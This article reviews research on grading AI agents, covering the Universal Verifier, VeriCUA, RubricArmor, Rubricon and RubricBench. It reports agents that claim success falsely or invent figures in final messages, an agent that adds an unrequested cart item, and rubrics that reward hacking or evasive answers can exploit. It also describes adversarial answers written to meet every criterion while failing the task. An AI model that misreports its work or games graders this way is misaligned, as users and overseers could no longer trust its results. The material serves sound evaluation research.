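When an AI agent books a flight or fills a shopping cart, the work happens on a website. The agent's final message only describes that work, whereas a research report contains the work to be scored. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a Microsoft Research system for grading such agents. It writes a rubric for each task and scores the full record of the attempt, including the agent's actions, the screenshots and the final message.

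A judge can't tell from the final message whether an agent succeeded, because agents that make mistakes often report success anyway. In one attempt, an agent had to look up how well an image-captioning model performed. It opened the right paper, whose abstract gave an improvement of 2.8% on a standard measure, but reported 6.2% in a message that showed no sign of the error. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that invented details in final messages were a main reason why an earlier automatic grader, from the WebVoyager benchmark, passed failed attempts.

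An agent's actions alone aren't enough to judge its success either. One agent found the right page of neighborhood maps for Brooklyn and extracted their names, but never gave the user the list.

### Four flaws in the rubrics

The early rubrics, which a language model wrote, often contained requirements that the task never stated. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on the website Eventbrite, then find songs by any of its performers on Spotify. The same attempt received these points under the old and new rubrics:

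| Criterion | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event's name, time and place | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket price | 0/1 | – |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | – |
| Names of the performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Three to five song titles | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Spotify links | 0/1 | – |
| **Total** | **5/9 = 56%** | **5/6 = 83%** |

The pass mark is 80%, so three invented criteria turned a pass into a failure. The fix was to tell the model to base every criterion on what the task requires, but the new rubric still specifies three to five songs, a number the user never mentioned.

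In a less clear-cut example, an agent had to find the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta and then the nearest coffee shop. The old rubric also required the hotel's price and address, and the attempt scored 2/8. Removing those two criteria would raise the score only to 2/4. The attempt scored 9/9 under the new rubric because it also received full points for finding the hotel, which had earned none under the old one.

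A second flaw was that one early mistake could make an agent fail several later criteria. An agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and report the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. If the rubric gives 2 points each for the list, the choice and the net worth, a judge that accepts only Kirkpatrick gives the attempt 2/6. The Universal Verifier gives it 4/6 because it scores each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent had found so far.

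This is nearly the reverse of GEAR, the training method that reduces credit for citations when the claim they support is wrong. GEAR's approach makes sense if the score is meant to measure how useful the answer is, because Timberlake's net worth is useless to someone who asked about Kirkpatrick. Independent scoring makes more sense for finding which steps an agent performs badly.

A third problem arose when the model wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single request. It tended to write lenient criteria that fitted what the agent had done. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest blue kettle and the agent buys a more expensive one. A model that can see the purchase might require only "a blue kettle at a reasonable price". Rosset and colleagues therefore have the model write the rubric from the task alone, before the attempt is scored in a separate request.

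*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Google that uses the opposite order. Its verifier inspects the application or the recording before writing the rubric, because a rubric written without this context may assume a file or button that the application doesn't have. The inspection happens after the agent has finished, so the rubric could again drift toward what the agent did. The system limits this risk by requiring every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's instruction. If the user asked the agent to save a note, for example, the verifier can look for it in the folder where the application keeps notes, but the rubric can't require the note to be saved there.

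Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable, a rubric with a criterion for each kind would deduct points for every correct purchase. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional. If the condition is false, the criterion's points are excluded from both the points earned and the points available.

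One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or a statement that no such flight was available. Checking for flights was worth 9 points in total, and reporting the seat price was worth another 4, which counted only if a flight existed. Flights did exist, and the agent scored 10/13. If there had been none, an agent that correctly said so would have scored 9/9. If the seat-price points had always counted, the same answer would have scored 9/13, or 69%, and failed.

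### Matching screenshots to criteria

A judge can easily miss a small error among dozens of screenshots, but looking only at the last few may leave out the moment when something went wrong. The Universal Verifier selects evidence separately for each criterion:

1. A model scores the rubric using only the agent's text record, without screenshots.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
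3. The program keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and a model describes what they show.
4. A model uses this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply and whether the rubric's assumptions were realistic.
5. A model scores the rubric again with the evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's message, the screenshot takes precedence.

In one task, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. Screenshots from the middle of the attempt were most relevant to identifying the product, and the last screenshot was most relevant to buying it. The agent lost a point for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

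Scoring twice helps catch invented claims. A judge that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to fill in support that the agent never had. Where the two scores differ, the system can look more closely. The process takes many requests; an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

The system also has rules for missing evidence. If an agent says that a business has no online booking, and none of the business's pages shows a booking button, the claim counts as supported. But an agent fails if it names the top hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions.

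A judge may also not receive all the evidence it needs. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, describe a judge at Scale AI that scored a financial memo from extracted text, without its charts. The judge gave credit for the chart criteria even though it noted that it could not verify the data. When the researchers added a model that could read the charts, the judge caught an error in a competing memo, where a bar showed a loss as a gain.

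### Good conduct and a successful outcome

An agent can do everything right and still fail because a website requires a login or a product is out of stock. The Universal Verifier therefore reports both a process score, which measures how well the agent carried out the task, and an outcome label, which records whether a reasonable user would consider it done.

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
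|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task correctly | Pass | Success |
| A login wall blocked the agent, which reported the problem | Pass | Failure |
| The agent got around the obstacle and delivered a correct result | Pass | Success |
| The agent chose the wrong product or date | Loses points | Failure if it affects the goal |
| The agent stopped before paying because it had no permission to pay | Pass | Success |
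| The agent added an unrequested item to the cart | Loses points | Failure |

The outcome label also prevents many small successes from hiding a serious error. Shi and colleagues took correct documents from 38 office tasks and changed the most important number in each. Of the 38 grading programs, 25 still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but averaging the failed check with the others lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

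The cart example comes from a task in which the agent had to compare shipping options for a car part. The agent added the part to the cart, which nobody had anticipated when writing the rubric. A separate step searches each attempt for such side effects and adds a criterion for any it finds. Here the new criterion was worth 2 points and the agent earned none, so the process score fell from 12/18 to 12/20. This is one answer to the shortage of penalties in rubrics, because the model writes the penalty after seeing what happened and nobody has to predict every harmful action.

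Separating the two results may also help in training. In a blog post, Rosset and colleagues describe training an 8-billion-parameter model on sets of 3,000 recorded attempts, each approved by a different grader. The model completed 20% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a web-agent benchmark, when an older grader had chosen the attempts, 24% when the outcome label had, and 28% when the process score had. With 9,000 attempts, both newer methods reached 29%, compared with 25% for the older grader. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the process score did better with the smaller sets because it let in some useful but imperfect attempts.

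### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft's own annotators labeled 140 of them, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labeled another 106. The two earlier graders in this table came with the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web benchmarks. Each pair of figures gives the Microsoft result, then the Browserbase result, for outcome labels:

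| Grader | Model | Kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

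A false positive is a failed attempt that the grader passes, and a false negative is a successful one that it rejects. The Universal Verifier had false positive rates of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 45% and 22% for the earlier graders, but those graders used older models and had no rubric. Giving WebVoyager's grader the newer model cut its false positive rate on the Microsoft set from 45% to 10%, most of the way to the Universal Verifier's 1%, but also made it reject many more successful attempts. The Universal Verifier's clearest advantage is therefore that it has few false positives while rejecting fewer successful attempts than the upgraded graders did on the Microsoft set.

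Kappa reached about 0.7 during development, but the Microsoft figure in the table is 0.64, averaged over three runs. Even that figure is probably too high, because the developers had used the same 140 attempts to improve the system.

The Browserbase attempts are a better test, but the labels behind the table's figures come from people who had already seen the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's agreement with the labels they had given beforehand was only 0.39 (kappa), compared with 0.57 between two people. The verifier also rejected 62% of the attempts that people had initially considered successful. This weakens the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

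Some of the people were clearly right to change their minds. One had approved the car an agent picked when asked for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, until the verifier pointed out a cheaper one in the search results. Of 34 changed outcome verdicts, 31 went from success to failure. Still, the experiment can't show how many people found a real mistake and how many deferred to a detailed explanation.

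The choice of grader greatly affects published results. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% according to the benchmark's own grader and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, the rates were 74.6% and 37.9%. If the Universal Verifier is too strict, as the first round of human labels suggests, the true rates lie in between.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in kappa during development. They call this estimate anecdotal in the paper, though their blog post states it without that qualification. They based it on how the score moved as they changed one part of the system after another, so the order of the changes could affect how much of the improvement is attributed to each.

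### An automated researcher

The expert who designed the verifier ran 32 experiments over three weeks. The team also gave the job to Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent. The agent received the design principles and the program but none of the instructions the expert had written for the models. It reached a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day, then stopped improving.

The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and added rules for individual mistakes, whereas the expert had looked for patterns across mistakes. For example, the verifier had failed one web agent for inferring, without proof, that most courses on Coursera are free to audit, and another for not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit. The expert responded with a general rule to separate minor complaints from critical failures, which improved agreement much more than separate corrections would have.

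When the automated researcher started from the expert's best version, it raised kappa above the expert's highest value. Its most effective change was to show the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, that model had to name a specific critical problem before it could declare a failure. However, identical instructions produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 in different runs, and the automated researcher was improving its score on the same 140 attempts. The gain over the expert may therefore be partly luck or overfitting.

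### When the rubric is sound but the judge is not

A judge can invent requirements even when the rubric is well written. In tests by Peng and colleagues covering 2,458 verdicts, nearly all the judges were less accurate on the logs of coding agents than on research reports. This may be partly because the logs were longer, averaging about 49,000 tokens compared with about 7,000 for the reports. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as mandatory or applied conditional criteria that the attempt had never triggered, errors that can also occur in rubrics themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

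Judges did much worse on the coding logs when asked about several criteria at once. With five criteria per request, one model, GLM-5.1, scored 35 percentage points lower. On research reports, the changes were mostly small. The Universal Verifier also rescores its whole rubric in one request, though by then it has already picked out the evidence for each criterion. Peng and colleagues tested text logs, not screenshots from shopping sites, so we can't tell from their study how much accuracy the Universal Verifier loses by scoring this way.

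Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helps only when the judge is usually right. If p is the chance that one verdict is correct, then for three independent votes

chance that the majority is correct = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting can't correct a judge that consistently misreads a criterion. With three independent votes, a judge that is right 70% of the time improves to 78%, but one that is right 40% of the time drops to 35%. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and after nine votes it got all of those wrong. For most models, three to five votes gave nearly all the benefit.

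### Checking what changed

The most direct evidence of success is the state of the website or computer after the agent has finished. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built six simulated websites, including an email service and a marketplace, to train newer Microsoft agents. For tasks that change something, a program compares the site's database before and after the attempt, and a model then checks that the intended change happened and that nothing else changed. On live websites, whose databases they cannot access, they use the Universal Verifier and keep attempts with a process score of at least 0.8.

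Sun and colleagues' system can read files and databases on the computer that the agent used, and it treats the agent's final message only as a claim to check. In three test environments, it rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. Its false positive rates were between 5% and 14%, compared with 15% to 28% for a judge that only looked at the supplied record. But the system gave no verdict in 18% to 30% of cases, and the researchers counted those as failures. This keeps false positives low but discards some successful attempts.

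## Finding flaws by attacking the rubric, then rewriting it

Developers often discover a rubric's faults from the scores it produces, and by then a model may already have trained on it. Two systems from October 2026, RubricArmor (Yang and colleagues) and Rubricon (Tkachenko and colleagues), look for faults beforehand by writing answers that ought to fail and checking whether they do. Both write a separate rubric for each question, so a repair can include facts specific to that question.

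### RubricArmor's loop

RubricArmor searches for an answer that meets every criterion and is still bad:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question alone, with equal weights.
2. An attacker reads the rubric and writes a complete, plausible answer that tries to meet every criterion while failing the task. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
3. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the answer on each criterion. If the answer misses one, the attacker may revise it and try again.
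4. A checker sees the question, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric. It decides whether the defect is real and serious.
5. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones.
6. The judge scores the same answer again. The change stands only if the answer now misses at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the new rubric.
7. The loop returns to step 2. It ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

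The earlier example answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location, so this answer loses marks.

A repair worded as "States that Paris is in Europe" would catch the error, but it would also take points from someone who replied only "Paris". "Does not place Paris outside Europe" catches the error without penalizing that answer. The reviewer has instructions to reject changes that exclude valid answers, which should rule out the stricter wording.

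A repair can also change an existing criterion. In another example, a rubric required a definition of convergence without giving the correct one, so a wrong definition passed. The repair added the correct definition to the criterion. On JudgeBench, the collection of difficult answer pairs, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement there came from better criteria rather than more criteria.

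### What the repairs gained

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. A rubric got credit when the better answer scored higher, and half credit for a tie. Rubrics written in one step averaged 70.11%. The best rival method, which refines criteria by comparing strong answers, reached 73.97%. RubricArmor reached 77.09% and came first on seven of the nine sets.

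The gains over one-step rubrics were very uneven:

| Test set | One step | RubricArmor | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (JudgeBench) | 53.7% | 67.1% | 13.4 |
| Math (JudgeBench) | 70.6% | 83.3% | 12.8 |
| Knowledge (JudgeBench) | 62.0% | 74.0% | 12.0 |
| Math (RM-Bench) | 77.6% | 86.2% | 8.6 |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 64.4% | 68.5% | 4.1 |
| Difficult chat (RewardBench) | 74.7% | 78.7% | 4.1 |
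| Coding (JudgeBench) | 69.2% | 72.6% | 3.4 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 69.0% | 71.7% | 2.7 |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | 89.9% | 91.6% | 1.7 |

The largest gains were on questions where a criterion can state the right answer. Repairs have to be self-contained, so the repairer may be writing the solution into the rubric instead of closing a loophole. Writing in the solution won't help much with open-ended advice.

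Two weaker versions of the system show how much its accuracy depends on writing a real bad answer. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.69%. On the difficult chat questions it fell to 69.1%, below the one-step rubrics, probably because some repairs penalized good answers for faults they didn't have. When the attacker wrote an ordinary answer that met the rubric, with no deliberate defect, accuracy was 72.80%. The full system gained 7.0 points over one-step rubrics, more than the two weaker versions' combined gain of 4.3 points. But both versions also left out the checker, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from confirming the defects.

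The choice of model to write the rubric can matter more than the loop. On JudgeBench as a whole, the loop raised the score of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the cheap model used for the main results, from 62.1% to 73.6%. GLM-5.1 scored 85.4% with one-step rubrics, and the loop raised that only to 86.3%. But on the other two benchmarks, the cheap model with the loop did better than GLM-5.1 without it.

The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user questions. Three benchmarks gave five measures for each model, and RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. Both exceptions were uncorrected win rates for Qwen2.5-7B, where a rival led by less than half a point. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval after correcting for length:

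| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| One step | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| Best rival | 22.8% | 32.4% | 42.2% |
| RubricArmor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

The leads over the best rival are small, and Yang and colleagues report no margins of error. They treat their results, corrected for length and style, as indirect evidence that the repaired rubrics reduce reward hacking. Attacking the finished rubrics with a different model would test this claim more directly.

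### Rubricon and the strong–weak gap

Rubricon relies less on attacks and more on ordinary answers from two models, one much better than the other. For each criterion it calculates the gap between their pass rates:

strong–weak gap = pass rate of the stronger model's answers − pass rate of the weaker model's answers

Tkachenko and colleagues used five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B, and had the judge check each answer three times. If the stronger model's answers pass a criterion in 12 of 15 checks and the weaker model's pass in 3 of 9, the gap between their pass rates is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A negative gap suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues had introduced the idea as a filter in their method for splitting and reweighting criteria.

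Rubricon drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the largest average gap. It then adds criteria in four steps:

- It takes over useful criteria from the other four drafts.
- It lists the requirements stated in the question and adds any that the rubric misses.
- It writes deliberately bad answers. A reviewer that sees only the question and one answer lists the defects, and the system turns any that the rubric misses into criteria.
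- It writes an answer that tries to meet the whole rubric. A reviewer lists what a good answer would still need, and these omissions become criteria too.

Finally, it prunes every criterion with a gap below −0.10, along with any that a model flags as possible to satisfy with a weak or evasive answer. The adding and pruning then run a second time.

To test the result, the researchers had eight other models answer each question and ranked the answers twice, once with Rubricon's rubric and once with a rubric written by experts. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, averaged over four benchmarks.

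| Stage | Correlation with expert ranking | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Draft with the largest gap | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria from other drafts added | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Missing requirements added | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Defects added | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Omissions added | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After the second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

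Nearly all the first-round improvement came from examining new answers and pruning. Choosing the best of five drafts, borrowing from the others, and rereading the question barely helped. This fits RubricArmor's results, where criticizing a rubric without writing an answer also achieved little.

Rubricon's correlation of 0.428 is 9% higher than the next-best result, 0.393, from the correlation-weighted version of Shen and colleagues' method. That is still a modest correlation, and an expert would often rank the answers quite differently. On human preferences between pairs of answers, Rubricon led by only half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

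The training result is stronger evidence. Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.9% on held-out HealthBench questions after training with Rubricon's rubrics and 70.8% after training with the rival method's, a relative gain of 4.5%. The scoring used physicians' criteria that neither method had seen. When two other judges rescored the same answers, Rubricon led by 2.7 and 3.5 points.

### When the stronger model has the flaw

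Using the strong–weak gap assumes that the stronger model's habits are a guide to quality. Suppose both models give a drug's usual dose without asking about kidney disease. Both have a pass rate of 0 on the criterion "asks about kidney disease", so its gap is 0. Pruning would keep this criterion, but the criterion lowers the average gap of its draft, which makes Rubricon less likely to choose that draft.

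A flaw does more damage when it is more common in the stronger model. Suppose the stronger model's answers are thorough but padded. It might pass "Leaves out irrelevant detail" in 3 of 15 checks, while the weaker model passes in 6 of 9. That is a gap of −0.47, so Rubricon would delete the criterion. It would keep "Mentions at least ten considerations", which would have a large positive gap. The rubric would then reward padding, and training would make the padding worse.

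The search for defects could add the deleted criterion back, but the next pruning would remove it again because the gap would be the same. GPT-5.1 also writes the bad answers and the new criteria, so it may not flag its own habits as defects.

An example from Tkachenko and colleagues shows pruning at its most useful and also a risk. Someone writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is turning pale. The physicians' rubric scores Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer above Gemini 2.5 Flash's, as does Rubricon's first draft. Rubricon then adds a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Claude calls it anaphylaxis while Gemini says it could be, so Gemini moves ahead. Pruning deletes the criterion because its gap is negative, which puts Claude back ahead.

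The filter was right by the physicians' standard, since none of their criteria penalized certainty. But it would have made the same decision if the stronger model had stated a wrong diagnosis with certainty.

Pruning removed six other criteria from that rubric, all absence-based, including not suggesting a delay in calling an ambulance and not giving advice that could increase the risk. An evasive answer like "I can't help with that" meets these criteria and would earn points under Rubricon's positive weights. The researchers argue that future answers are unlikely to contain such errors and that no rubric can cover every possible error.

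That is reasonable for ranking good models, but Scale AI's medical experiment showed that training can produce behavior that no example answer contained. Turning the criteria into penalties under Rubricon's subtraction formula would keep the protection without rewarding evasive answers.

### Where attacks fall short

Both systems depend on models to check other models. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs and then assess one another's feedback. Most of the models recognized more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. RubricArmor's checker similarly has to decide whether a criticism of an answer is right.

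Suppose an attacker names 70 real defects and 30 imaginary ones. A checker that confirms 96% of the real defects and 75% of the imaginary ones would confirm about 67 real and 22 imaginary defects, so about a quarter of the confirmed defects would be imaginary. Newer models may confirm fewer imaginary defects, and RubricArmor's reviewer might reject some of the changes prompted by the rest. The system improved accuracy on all nine test sets, so the benefit of the real repairs outweighed any harm from false alarms.

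An error that all the models share is harder to catch. By default, the same model serves as RubricArmor's attacker, checker, repairer and reviewer. If it wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, the attacker won't flag that claim as a defect and the checker won't confirm it as one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker's errors can spread into the rubric. Using a different model as the checker would help, but it might also change the results a lot, as happened when Qin and colleagues changed the verifier in their test of impossible questions.

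Qin and colleagues also found that whether a rubric can be exploited depends largely on luck. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 difficult tasks. For 27 of the tasks, the attacker could exploit some of the six but not others. A developer could therefore attack several drafts and start from the one that is hardest to exploit, which might be a better way to choose than the strong–weak gap.

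A repair can also be too narrow. RubricArmor's acceptance test wouldn't catch this because it rescores only the answer that prompted the repair. In the Paris example, the next attacker could give the city's location correctly but invent its population. A general criterion such as "makes no false statements about Paris" would cover both errors but would be ungrounded. The loop may also stop because the attacker fails to find the remaining loopholes. The repair method for reusable rubrics was stricter because it tested each edit on separate data.

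RubricArmor's attacks find only criteria that are too lenient, because they search for bad answers that score 100% and no step searches for good answers that the rubric rejects. Over-strict criteria were the most common fault that Snorkel's experts found in human-written rubrics, and repeated tightening could add more of them. Rubricon's pruning may remove some, if the stronger model's answers fail them more often than the weaker model's do. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried to find flaws by comparing answers with an expert's reference answer, but they dropped the idea because the new criteria required the expert's particular choices.

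Every added criterion increases the computation needed for scoring and gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. After two rounds, Rubricon's rubrics for the legal and financial questions in PRBench averaged 38.8 criteria, compared with 16.6 in the experts' rubrics. Building a rubric also takes a lot of computation, because checking five drafts of about 20 criteria three times on eight answers requires nearly 2,500 verdicts for a single question before any refinement.

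Pooling all the criteria from the five drafts gave an average of 103 criteria per rubric and a correlation of 0.402. Rubricon achieved a higher correlation, 0.428, with a third as many criteria. The researchers also asked models to remove near-duplicates. Deleting every criterion that any model flagged removed distinct criteria too, while deleting only those that all the models flagged left many duplicates.

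### How far generated rubrics are from human ones

*RubricBench*, published in March 2026, measures how much is left to fix. It has 1,147 pairs of answers with a human preference for each. People wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria from the question alone, so that particular answers would not influence them. Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one:

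| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics made all seven judges tested 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate than their own rubrics did. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two human criteria per question.

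The generated rubrics often missed the point of the question. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% beat one that asked. RubricArmor could catch this flaw only if its attacker identified inventing a rate as a defect.

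More computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Extra rounds of refinement lowered it slightly, from 46.7% to 45.7%, and left Gemini-3-Flash's at about 58%. Those rounds did not use attacks, so they don't rule out a benefit from RubricArmor. Rubricon was tested on the same pairs and chose correctly 59.8% of the time. That test used a different judge and ignored pairs with nearly equal scores, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but there is no sign that Rubricon closed the gap.

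The benchmark probably makes generated rubrics look worse than they are on ordinary questions. Its makers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The makers also counted 54% to 76% of the criteria from five automatic methods as "hallucinated" because nothing in the human rubric matched them, though some may have been valid requirements that people left out.

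Good rubrics didn't eliminate the judges' own errors either. In one case, the human rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer supplied only a fragment, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

### People who change their criteria as they read

The people who wrote those rubrics had to decide what mattered before seeing any answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often can't do this fully. In their study, nine experienced developers used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark answers as good or bad, and picks automatic checks that agree with those marks. The developers had a language model extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

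Five of the nine developers changed their criteria as they marked, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that most were. Some developers changed earlier marks, while one gave a mark they disagreed with to stay consistent with previous ones.

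Reading answers also revealed that developers could mean different things by the same criterion. All nine developers wanted no hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both developers the same check, which looked for the "#" character. This check matched what the second developer wanted but not what the first wanted.

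The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting them to the model's outputs. A new model or prompt could lead the developers to change the criteria again. The researchers compare this to teachers adjusting a rubric when they discover common mistakes and then regrading earlier work.

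Changing a criterion after reading answers doesn't always improve it. Relaxing "all" to "most" might correct a rule that was too rigid, or it might lower the standard to suit a model that couldn't meet it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raised this question after finding similar changes among subject experts and ordinary users. Once they read answers, they gave less prominence to some of their earlier concerns, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. Ordinary users focused on clarity, format and tone, and paid less attention to technical correctness. Language models also based criteria on the answers they saw.

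RubricArmor and Rubricon revise rubrics in the same way, so they too can fit a rubric too closely to the answers used to revise it. Testing the new rubric on answers not used in the revision helps detect this, and both papers do so. But the test needs an outside standard, such as an expert's rubric or a known better answer. For a new question that has neither, somebody still has to judge which answers are good.

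Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics. The bad answers from an attack would help them see what the rubric lets through. Experts would also need to read some good answers that scored badly, to find criteria that are too strict. One developer who used EvalGen thought everyone should have to read at least 20 answers before choosing criteria.
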